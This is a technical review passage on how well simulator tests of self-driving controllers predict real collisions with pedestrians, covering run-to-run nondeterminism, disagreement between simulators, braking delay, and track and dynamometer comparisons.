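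Rare collisions are also hard to measure with paired tests. If a good controller fails one encounter in 100,000, 100 paired tests will almost certainly contain no collision on either side. The estimated correction would be zero, but the tests could not rule out a real failure probability as high as 3%. Paired tests are much more informative for encounters that the controller often fails, or for measures that vary in every run, such as the closest distance to the pedestrian. Using that distance to draw conclusions about collisions would require separate evidence that the two are linked.

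Testers can also use simulation to choose which scenarios to try on the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) does this, and updates its predictions as real results come in. It favours scenarios with a high predicted risk of severe failure and those in regions that earlier tests have hardly covered. This should find more failures per real trial than random selection. As in a simulated search, however, the share of trials that fail is not an estimate of the collision rate, because the scenarios were not chosen according to how often they occur in real driving.

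## Repeated runs, other simulators and measured differences from reality

Physical tests are expensive, so a cheaper first check is to repeat a simulated test in the same simulator or a different one. If the collision count changes when nobody has altered the controller, part of that count must come from something other than the controller. Agreement between the runs would not prove that the simulator matches the road, because both could contain the same error.

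### CARLA's 2018 re-run

In April 2018, CARLA's developers retested two of the three original controllers on the 2017 tasks in a newer version of the simulator. felipecode (2018), in *CARLA 0.8.2*, reported averages and standard deviations over three runs. The table compares the average distance between pedestrian collisions, in kilometres, with the single figures from 2017.

| Condition | Reinforcement learner, 2017 | Reinforcement learner, 2018 | Imitation learner, 2017 | Imitation learner, 2018 |
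|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weathers | 17.8 | 5.4 ± 2.0 | 6.35 | 3.3 ± 0.2 |
| Training town, new weathers | 20.6 | 7.3 ± 1.9 | 11.2 | 5.0 ± 0.9 |
| New town, training weathers | 2.55 | 2.0 ± 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |
| New town, new weathers | 2.99 | 2.8 ± 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |

felipecode describes the success rates as very close to the originals, which is true of most of them. Pedestrian collisions are another matter. In the training town, both controllers hit people roughly two to three times as often as before, while in the new town their rates changed much less.

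The post attributes the small discrepancies in success rates to randomness and slight changes in how textures looked. Its release notes also list a change to pedestrians, who now detected vehicles within a narrower angle so that they would no longer stop when a car passed nearby. Less cautious pedestrians could well lead to more collisions, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The same change applied in the new town, where the reinforcement learner's pedestrian collision rate hardly changed. In the training town, that controller also hit other cars every 240 metres instead of every 580, and static objects every 200 metres instead of every 420, and the change to pedestrians does not explain the extra collisions with static objects.

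Chance may account for some of the difference in pedestrian collisions. A standard deviation of 2.0 on an average of 5.4 is about what chance would produce if runs averaged seven such collisions. The 2017 figure would correspond to about two over the same distance. A controller that averages seven would have two or fewer in about 3% of runs. There were far too many collisions with static objects for chance to have doubled the number. Either the controller drove worse in the new version or the new benchmark software counted collisions differently, and the published results do not show which.

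Anyone comparing a new controller with an old one therefore needs to run both in the same version of CARLA. Copying the old controller's collision rate from a paper could make the new one look three times better or worse than it is.

### Why identical runs diverge

felipecode named two sources of randomness that remain even within one version. Texture loading times varied slightly, which changed the camera images, and the software that moved the pedestrians did not always give the same result. A video compares two runs driven by CARLA's own autopilot on the same machine with the same random seeds. The images are almost identical for the first 20 seconds. Then one pedestrian bumps into another, the car has to wait longer, and the two runs diverge.

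CARLA inherits part of this problem from its game engine. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) that a game engine spreads its work over many processor cores, and the order in which the cores finish can depend on what else the computer is doing. Rounding errors repeat exactly if the operations run in the same order, but a different order can give a slightly different answer, which players of a game would never notice.

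Chance and colleagues measured the effect by scripting six encounters at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6 and running each one 1,000 times, in synchronous mode with a fixed time step. They ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the computer's processors by up to 95%. They calculated the standard deviation of every road user's position around its average path at each moment and reported the largest value. They set a limit of 1 cm because a larger error could make a collision hard to distinguish from a near miss.

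| Encounter | Largest deviation under any load | Largest deviation before any collision, at up to 75% load |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

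The 59 cm variation arose after the impact, when the car that had hit the pedestrian took a different path from run to run. About five seconds later, the other car's path began to vary too, although that car was not involved in the collision. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend ending a test at the first collision. The CARLA Leaderboard lets the car keep driving after a collision, so the second and third collisions on a route are probably less repeatable than the first.

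Some deviations are also so rare that a short check can miss them. In preliminary tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three differed by more than 10 cm. A tester who made only 100 runs would have had about a 74% chance of seeing no deviation that large.

### Repeatability with a learned controller

The cars in those tests followed fixed waypoints. A learned controller can amplify a small difference, because a slightly different image may lead it to brake slightly later, which changes the next image. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++ ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes in CARLA 0.9.15 for their paper *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They call a route "flaky" if the number of infractions of any type differed between runs. They found that 96 routes (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of those produced three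 or more different sets of infractions.

On one motorway route, a car in the next lane was supposed to cut in. In one run, it accelerated, cut in ahead of TransFuser++ and caused a severe collision that ended the attempt. In another, it changed lanes while still behind TransFuser++, and the collision was mild enough for TransFuser++ to recover and finish the route.

On 217 of the 220 routes, the sensor data from repeated runs differed within the first three observations, so most of the differences seem to start when CARLA sets up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds. Small differences are enough to produce that figure, because their measure multiplies together the similarities of every observation and action so far. At 20 steps per second, 12 seconds gives 240 observations and 240 actions, and an average similarity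 of 99.5% brings the product down to 9%.

Pedestrian collisions varied much less than collisions with vehicles. Across the 96 flaky routes, the standard deviation of the pedestrian count averaged 0.01, against 0.32 for vehicles, but the pedestrian average is low partly because most of these routes have no pedestrian hazard. If a count changes at all over ten runs, its standard deviation is at least 0.3, so an average of 0.01 means that the pedestrian count changed on at most three routes. Three routes would be a very small share of all 220, but a fifth of the 15 that have a pedestrian in their name. On the least stable route, the standard deviation was 0.63, so the pedestrian counts of at least two runs must have differed by two or more.

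Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also ran every test ten times, but with randomly generated traffic scenes. They tested three kinds of driving software in CARLA: its built-in controller, the modular system Pylot, and TransFuser. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

| Requirement | Built-in controller (1,000 tests) | Pylot (1,000 tests) | TransFuser (100 tests) |
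|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6.0% | 1.2% | 40% |
| Keep away from other vehicles | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4% |
| Keep away from sidewalks and static objects | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach the destination | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |

The pedestrians in these scenes stood still on the sidewalk, so none of the percentages applies to people crossing the road. For TransFuser, the lane-keeping verdict changed in 40% of tests, but the verdict on distance from other vehicles changed in only 4%.

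The unstable tests should not be dismissed as simulator errors. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of them and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the street disappeared from under the car. In nine others, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and avoided it in the rest, and each run looked normal when watched alone. In another eight, the car behaved more strangely, suddenly starting to turn around on itself, but Amini and colleagues think such behaviour deserves investigation because it may reveal a controller close to losing stability.

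#### How many runs to count

The number of failures counted can vary widely depending on how a tester combines repeated runs. Pylot broke the rule on distance from other vehicles at least once in ten runs in 66 of 1,000 tests, but a single run of each test found only 19 failures. The result changed between runs in 64 tests. If these figures cover the same 1,000 tests, as seems likely, Pylot also passed almost all of the 66 failed tests in at least one run.

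The figure of 66 is more useful for finding faults, but using it to estimate how often the system fails would give 6.6%, far above the failure rate of about 1.9% in a typical run. Reporting the number of failures for each test, such as three failures in ten runs, would serve both purposes.

Random variation also makes it hard to measure small differences between controllers with a benchmark. If each of the 96 flaky Bench2Drive routes had an independent, even chance of success in each run, the overall success rate would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because some of these routes fail every time and vary only in their number of infractions. Still, one run of each controller would be weak evidence for a lead of one or two points. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment to learn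 how unstable the set-up is.

Variation between runs isn't necessarily unrealistic, because a real car and pedestrian would never repeat an encounter exactly. A collision in three runs out of ten is a useful warning that the car has little margin. It does not mean that the real probability of a collision is 30%, because the variation comes from processor timing and texture loading rather than from the ways real encounters vary. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat non-determinism as complicating measurement of the reality gap, not as part of it.

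### The same pedestrian in two simulators

Running a test in a second simulator can expose errors that repeating it in the first would miss. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of PeVi, an automotive supplier's pedestrian-detection system, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. PeVi warns the driver about a pedestrian ahead but doesn't brake.

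The scene was as simple as possible, with a car driving along a straight road and a pedestrian crossing from the right. Borg and colleagues removed the buildings and shadows from PreScan to make its version more like the one in Pro-SiVIC. But the pedestrian was still a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and a different running style, and mountains hid the horizon in Pro-SiVIC.

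An automated search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed to find dangerous encounters, in which the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or within half a second of hitting them. The search produced 400 such encounters in each simulator. Borg and colleagues counted a safety violation when an encounter was dangerous and PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then reran each simulator's 400 encounters in the other simulator.

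| Transfer | Violations that remained | Violations that disappeared | New violations | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 | 151 | 38 | 189 of 400 (47%) |
| Pro-SiVIC to PreScan | 212 of 236 | 24 | 0 | 24 of 400 (6%) |

Someone who tried only the second transfer would have concluded that the simulators agreed well. In the first transfer, there were 83 encounters that were dangerous in both simulators but where PeVi's detection worked in only one, Pro-SiVIC in 45 cases and PreScan in 38. Comparing the total number of detections would have hidden most of these differences, because they partly cancel out.

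Many other verdicts changed because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. This happened in 125 encounters moved between the simulators in one direction and 124 moved in the other, about 31% each time. PeVi never brakes, so its decisions could not have caused this. The simulators must have moved the car or the pedestrian differently in response to the same instructions. In 59 of the encounters moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, the closest distance changed by five metres or more.

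These percentages probably overstate the disagreement on ordinary crossings. The search selected encounters because they were dangerous in the first simulator, often by a small margin, so a slight change in timing could make them safe. Nearly half of the verdicts changed in this set, but the share could be much lower for pedestrians who cross far ahead of the car.

Results from the two simulators also suggested different causes of failure. Borg and colleagues used decision trees to find simple conditions that separated failures from successes. In PreScan the main condition was a car speed above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC it was a combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only conclusion that held in both was that PeVi failed in all the generated encounters at 72 km/h or more. That finding is much more credible than one from a single simulator, although both simulators could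 share an unrealistic sensor model.

Some researchers test driving software by checking whether simulators agree. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gives priority to failures that occur in both. The combined results predicted the software's failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle or place, better than either simulator did alone. Because the twin is also virtual, this is not direct evidence about a physical car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies similar reasoning to unstable tests, on the expectation that verdicts are more reliable when simulators agree. But a real failure may appear in only one simulator, perhaps because only that one models glare, so such a failure should still be investigated.

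Borg and colleagues did not include CARLA and warn that the differences could be larger or smaller there. Two other teams reported results from both CARLA and another simulator. Amini and colleagues found that up to 74% of verdicts changed between runs in BeamNG, which was less stable than CARLA. Osikowicz and colleagues found only three unstable scenarios out of 1,000 in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. Both teams used different driving software in each simulator, so the contrast could come from the software as much as from the simulator. A proper replication would test one controller in the same pedestrian encounters in CARLA and another simulator.

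### From the camera to the brakes

A comparison with reality can examine each step between the pedestrian appearing and the car stopping. For example, a pedestrian might appear 7 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 4.3 metres to stop. That leaves 2.7 metres, or about a third of a second, for the system to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes.

#### Camera images and pedestrian detectors

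A simulated image can differ from a photograph because of inaccuracies in the virtual street or the virtual camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues illustrate four differences between a real recording and a similar simulated scene: the overall look of the image, the shape of a vehicle, the road markings and the figure of a road user.

One way to learn whether such differences matter is to run the same pedestrian detector on both kinds of image. HABIT's developers did this and got similar results on both, but an average detection rate doesn't show when the misses happen. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in eight images out of 100, both in CARLA and on the road, so its detection rate is 92% in both. At 30 km/h and 20 images per second, the car moves 42 cm between images. If the misses in CARLA are scattered, each one has little effect. If the misses on the road are the first eight images,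 the car travels 3.3 metres before it can react, and it hits the pedestrian.

A more useful comparison would match clothing, light and background, and record the pedestrian's distance when the controller first detects them and keeps detecting them. For an end-to-end controller, which may have no separate detector, researchers could compare when it begins to brake.

#### Lidar and radar

Lidar may receive only a few reflections from a distant person. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 2 degrees apart vertically, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres spans about five beams across and one or two from top to bottom, which gives between five and ten points. If dark clothing or rain removed three of those points on a real street, the software might miss the person. Osikowicz and colleagues mention that a simulator can drop weak lidar returns at random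 to imitate such losses. Checking whether it drops the right ones requires measurements of real people at known distances.

To simulate radar, a simulator has to model how strongly a body reflects radio waves. Borg and colleagues list this, along with camera optics and sensor resolution, among the hidden settings that may have made PreScan and Pro-SiVIC give different results. PeVi's sensor component estimates the time left before an impact, and PeVi records four seconds if the sensor does not detect the pedestrian or the pedestrian stays far away. When encounters were moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, the lowest estimate changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of 400 cases. A change that large usually means the sensor detected a nearby pedestrian in only one of the simulators. The car and the pedestrian also moved differently in the two simulators, which caused some of these changes.

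#### Braking and delay

Even with perfect detection, the verdict depends on how soon the brakes act and how hard they slow the car. The distance needed to stop is

d = v·t + v² / (2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. The table applies this to the car at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, with the pedestrian 7 metres ahead. The delays and decelerations are illustrative, not measurements of CARLA or of a particular car.

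| Delay | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 8 m/s² | 5.2 m | Stops 1.8 m before the pedestrian |
| 0.1 s | 6 m/s² | 6.6 m | Stops 0.4 m before the pedestrian |
| 0.4 s | 8 m/s² | 7.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at 12 km/h |
| 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 9.1 m | Hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h |

If the first row describes the simulator and the last row describes the road, the controller passes the simulated test and hits a real person. The delay matters more than the brakes in this example, because weaker brakes alone still let the car stop just short of the pedestrian, while the longer delay causes a collision even with strong brakes. CARLA's synchronous mode can hide this kind of delay.

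The two set-ups give different verdicts only when the pedestrian appears between 5.2 and 9.1 metres ahead. At shorter distances both cars hit the pedestrian, and at longer ones both stop. If pedestrians appeared evenly at every distance up to 40 metres, the verdicts would differ in about 10% of encounters. If a test designer spread them only between 4 and 10 metres to make the test harder, that would rise to about 66%. The same error in the brakes and timing can therefore look more serious when more of the encounters are hard. This may partly explain why so many verdicts changed in the experiment by Borg and colleagues, whose search had collected close calls.

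An engineer can measure these quantities without a pedestrian by sending the same brake commands to a real car and its CARLA model, both starting from the same speed. The engineer then compares the time before each begins to slow, its deceleration and its stopping distance. The tests need to include gentle commands, such as the 0.05 brake input in the study of hidden pedestrians, because a model that matches a real car under full braking could still be wrong under gentle braking. The engineer should also time the controller, from the arrival of an image to the start of braking, on the computer that the real car will carry.

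### Realistic scenes and matching verdicts

Researchers studying the reality gap have worked more on making simulation match reality than on finding out how each mismatch affects test results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues selected from 4,195 publications, 76% try to reduce the gap, mostly by working on scenarios, road users and perception, and 94% report some procedure for measuring the gap or validating the result. But only 61 studies, about a quarter, report measurements from more than one of four categories: sensors and perception, the behaviour of the driving system, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes.

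A study that uses only one family of measurements might show that a new rendering method produces images closer to photographs, without measuring driving behaviour, such as whether the controller brakes at the right moment, or safety outcomes, such as whether it still hits anyone. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even measurements from several families do not show that one difference caused another. To show that, researchers have to change one part at a time. For example, they could keep the scenario fixed, replace CARLA's default brake settings with measured ones, and count how many verdicts change.

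The braking example shows that better images alone cannot ensure that simulated results match real ones. Even if the controller detected every pedestrian at exactly the right moment both in simulation and on the road, the longer delay on the road would still lead to a collision. Conversely, a crude figure made of flat colours could give the right result if the controller happened to recognise it at the same distance as a real person. That agreement would be fragile, since a new version of the controller might respond to the crude figure differently.

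People's opinions of a simulation are less direct evidence about its test results. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate the safety and realism of simulated drives from 1 to 5. The drives ran in CARLA and in BeamNG.tech, a version of BeamNG, and participants watched them on a screen and then through a virtual-reality headset. In some of the CARLA drives they could control the car's speed with a keyboard, and one group experienced a crash.

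The ratings varied with how complicated the scene was and whether the participant could influence the car. Judgements of realism also varied with the participant's age, so a high realism score could reflect the audience as much as the simulator. Viewers might also fail to notice an extra 0.3 seconds of delay, which was enough to cause a collision in the braking example. A neural network may respond to image details that people ignore, so a simulated street that looks convincing to a person may still differ from real streets in ways that affect the controller.

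Human judgement is more useful for checking what a test measures. In this experiment, a car passed the test as long as it stayed in its lane. Birchler and colleagues give the example of a car in CARLA that passed despite driving through a red light, which most people would call unsafe. Viewers can notice a missing requirement like this without understanding the simulator's physics. The experiment included no physical runs of the same drives, which researchers would need to learn whether viewers' realism scores predict where a simulator's pass or fail results are correct.

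## The same tests in simulation and on a track

Measuring images and brakes separately doesn't show whether a whole test would end the same way in reality. To find out, researchers can stage the same encounter in a simulator and on a track, with the same driving software, and compare the results. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy.

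### A hesitating pedestrian

The car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with lidar and three cameras. It ran version 3.5 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and the perception module uses neural networks to find obstacles in the lidar data. The tests took place at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in Concord, California. The team scanned and photographed one area of the site and built a digital twin of it in LGSVL, an open-source simulator from LG, whose engineers took part in the study.

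In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. Three things vary:

- how long after the car sets off the pedestrian starts walking (7 to 15 seconds);
- how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres);
- how long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds).

Fremont and colleagues called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, and its side is only 0.95 metres from it. A run in which the pedestrian is 2.4 metres from the car's centre therefore counts as unsafe whether the pedestrian is in front of the car and almost touching the bumper, or beside it with well over a metre to spare.

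A falsification search ran 1,294 versions of the scenario in the simulator, and about 2% (roughly 26) were unsafe. The team picked seven versions to repeat on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Three were "marginal", meaning safe but with settings close to those of unsafe versions. The other two were safe, and so were all the versions with similar settings. The table gives the closest distance, in metres, between car and pedestrian in each run.

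| Version | In simulation | On the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
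| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The published percentages come from these 23 runs. Eight used versions that were unsafe in simulation, and five of those runs were also unsafe on the track (62.5%). The other 15 used versions that were safe in simulation, and 14 of those runs were also safe on the track (93.3%). The car hit the dummy once.

### What 23 runs can show

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first percentage and 68% to nearly 100% for the second. But the eight unsafe runs repeat only two versions, and the other 15 repeat five. If the correlation between repeats were 0.2, the eight runs would provide about as much information as five independent ones, and the first interval would widen to roughly 15% to 95%. The two versions gave similar results, 2 of 4 and 3 of 4, so there is no sign of a strong correlation, but two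 versions are too few to estimate it.

No confidence interval accounts for how the team chose the versions. Both unsafe versions came from the same cluster of settings. The simulator also produced unsafe runs when the pedestrian started late, but those were harder to stage with the track equipment. The 62.5% figure therefore applies to only one part of one scenario.

The evidence that the simulator had some predictive value is stronger than the evidence for either percentage. The two versions that were unsafe in simulation had the highest shares of unsafe runs on the track. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, the chance of this would be 1 in 21, because there are 21 ways to pick two versions out of seven. This supports the team's main claim that simulation can help choose cases worth the expense of a track test.

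The 93.3% figure is weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted, because safe versions far outnumbered unsafe ones in simulation. If the track percentages held for all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the 26 unsafe versions would be unsafe on the track, along with about 85 of the 1,268 safe ones. Most of the dangerous encounters would then have passed in simulation. The real number of missed failures is probably much lower, because ten of the 15 runs used marginal versions, chosen for being close to failures, and the one unsafe run was among them. All five runs of the two clearly safe versions were safe, but five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

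The simulated distance alone was a poor predictor of the result on the track. Marginal 3 had one of the widest gaps in simulation, 5.85 metres, but a very near miss on the track, at 1.94 metres.

### Why the track runs differed

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of disagreement. The car may have started from a slightly different place because of GPS error. The simulator's physics was incomplete, its lidar returned fewer points than the real one, and its camera images were synthetic. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which could change its timing.

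The dummy added another source of error. It stood on a motor-pulled platform that crossed the road but could not start automatically after a set delay. Someone started a countdown when the car began to move, then triggered the dummy by hand when the time ran out.

To separate the trigger from the other causes, the team simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the dummy's actual timing from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in position or time. If one path is a metre off at a single point, or runs a second late throughout, the distance is 1. The distance between the track runs and their simulations averaged 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4. Inaccurate triggering can't explain the larger figures, because the simulations used the timing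 from the track.

Part of the remaining difference had identifiable causes. Apollo would not start from the real car's position in the simulator, so the team moved the starting position slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the effect of a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was good enough to produce similar runs, but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

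The differences among the repeated simulations also affect how to interpret the 62.5%. The search seems to have simulated each version only once, and Unsafe 1 failed by just 27 centimetres. It might have passed in a second simulation, in which case some of the disagreement with the track was ordinary variation between runs.

#### Causes of the unsafe runs

The team replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to see where Apollo went wrong. In four, the planner alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and trying to pass first. In one, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it kept moving. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second beforehand. The car braked at first, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy stood in the road, and hit it.

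A planner that keeps switching between plans could do so in almost any simulator, since the fault does not depend on how realistic the images are. A one-second gap in detection is harder to reproduce, because it may depend on exactly which lidar points came back from the dummy. The diagnosis covers only the track runs, so when a test failed both in simulation and on the track, the two failures may have had different causes.

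### How the result was stretched

Later researchers have used these percentages to support much broader claims. In *COLA*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023) studied how delays in a car's computers affect safety. They sped up the slowest reactions of two driving systems, Apollo 5.5 and Autoware, and tested the changes in CARLA. To justify using CARLA, they cite the GoMentum study as having verified "the fidelity of safety testing in the Carla simulator". In an appendix, they say the study found that 62% of unsafe simulated behaviours led to "real crashes" and 93% of safe ones were safe in real life. They conclude that their own results should transfer well to road tests.

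The original study does not support this.

| | Fremont and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | LGSVL | CARLA |
| Place | Digital twin of the track itself | No matching real site |
| Scenarios | One right turn with one pedestrian | 8,329 scenarios of many kinds |
| Software | Apollo 3.5 | Apollo 5.5 and Autoware 1.12.0 |
| Meaning of "unsafe" | Within 2.5 metres, centre to centre | Described as a real crash |

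Replacing "unsafe" with "crash" makes a large difference. Only one of the eight runs ended in a collision (12.5%), and even assuming the runs were independent, the 95% interval extends from below 1% to 53%.

Liu and colleagues report that their changes prevented 93% of Apollo's crashes in 329 difficult scenarios. The figure comes from comparing the same software before and after the changes in the same simulator, so errors that affect both versions equally would partly cancel out. It is unrelated to the 93.3% from the track. They also ran the driving software on a separate computer from CARLA, which makes its delays more realistic.

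Even so, the result depends on details of CARLA that a study of LGSVL cannot validate. The changes cut Apollo's worst delay from 203 to 124 milliseconds. At 25 km/h, a car travels only 55 centimetres in the time saved. If most of the crashes were prevented by margins that small, a modest error in the simulated brakes could change many of the outcomes.

### One small car in four kinds of test

The GoMentum study listed possible causes of disagreement but had few ways to test them one at a time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this by replacing the virtual parts of a test with real ones in stages. They used a Donkey Car, a small robot car for research, and its digital twin in a simulator built on the Unity game engine. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid stationary obstacles on indoor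 tracks a few metres across.

They ran the same courses in four ways:

- **Software-in-the-loop.** The car, its sensors and its surroundings were all virtual.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop.** The real car moved around the room while cameras tracked its position. The simulator placed the virtual car at the same position and sent the controller simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality.** The real car used its own sensors, and the software added virtual obstacles to the real data.
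- **Real.** The car, sensors and obstacles were all physical.

One controller was an end-to-end network that had learned to steer from about 180,000 real camera images. The other was a modular system that grouped lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them, without learned perception. The table shows how many runs ended with a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Controller and course | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
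|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

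On the hard course, the fully simulated test gave false alarms for the end-to-end controller and false confidence for the modular one. In the unfamiliar room, the end-to-end controller passed every simulated run and failed every real one. A team that had run only the easy course would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

Perception caused most of the disagreement. The end-to-end controller still failed all five runs on the hard course when it drove a real car using simulated images. It passed all five when it received real images with virtual obstacles added. When the team bypassed the modular controller's perception and gave its planner the exact position of each obstacle, the controller passed all eight runs in simulation and all eight on the real course. The simulated steering had large errors, with left turns about 45% too tight, but they did not change these pass-or-fail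 results.

Privileged information in CARLA bypasses perception in the same way, and here it would have hidden every failure of the modular controller.

The samples are small, so the modular controller's results on the hard course, with no failures in eight simulated runs and four in eight real ones, could differ by luck. If the four failures were equally likely to fall in any of the 16 runs, they would all be in simulation or all be in real runs about 8% of the time. The end-to-end results are more convincing because every run in a cell had the same outcome. The controller ran on the same workstation in all four kinds of test, so the experiment could not reveal problems caused by a slower computer in the car.

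Lambertenghi and colleagues counted the same number of failures in mixed reality as in the real tests on every course. This is promising for the method, but the virtual obstacles were stationary, and they aligned less well with real ones at the edge of the image or at 1.6 metres than at close range. A distant pedestrian walking in from the side would therefore be a harder case.

*Mind the Gap!* by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) tested lane-keeping networks on a small car and its digital twin. Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies, cite it as evidence that failures in simulation may transfer only partially to the matching physical vehicle. They also caution that physical runs with a scaled car do not by themselves establish that results transfer to a full-size one. A small robot moving at walking pace or less needs very little braking distance, so braking errors that would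 matter on a street may not show up.

### CARLA and a real car on rollers

With a full-size car, the vehicle's own response can decide the result. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, connected CARLA to a Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive without going anywhere. The controller was Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that uses a learned vision model. Each step went as follows:

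1. CARLA rendered the view ahead of the virtual car and sent the image to Openpilot.
2. Openpilot sent steering, throttle and brake commands to the real car.
3. The team's software read the car's wheel speeds and steering angle.
4. It calculated how far the car would have moved on a road, and CARLA moved the virtual car by that amount.

For comparison, they ran the same tests in software alone, with CARLA's physics model in place of the RAV4.

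In the main test, the car accelerated to 30 mph (48 km/h) towards a stationary lead vehicle 125 metres ahead. The test covered nine combinations of weather, light and lead vehicle, with five runs of each. With the real car, many runs ended in a collision or near miss. The software-only runs were generally much safer, because the virtual car responded more strongly to the same kinds of command. Both set-ups used CARLA's images, so better graphics would not have removed this difference in response.

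The size of the difference is specific to this set-up. The virtual car had the wheelbase of a Tesla Model Y, and the team matched only its weight and steering ratio to the RAV4. Measured brake settings might have brought the results much closer. The team also switched off the radar that Openpilot normally uses alongside its camera, so the collisions do not show that an ordinary RAV4 running Openpilot would hit a stopped car.

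Openpilot also often overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, especially when it was a black sedan, and the car came closer to a collision when the overestimate was larger. Across the 45 runs, the correlation between the average overestimate and the shortest time to collision was −0.89. The car stopped most safely in sun glare, which would dazzle a human driver. Beck and colleagues could not explain this, and without matching runs on a road, it isn't clear whether real sunlight would have the same effect or whether the result comes from the way CARLA draws glare.

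The dynamometer results are compatible with those from the small car. The Donkey Car had to steer around obstacles at low speed, so detecting them mattered most. The RAV4 had to stop from 48 km/h, where an extra 0.3 seconds of delay adds 4 metres to the stopping distance.

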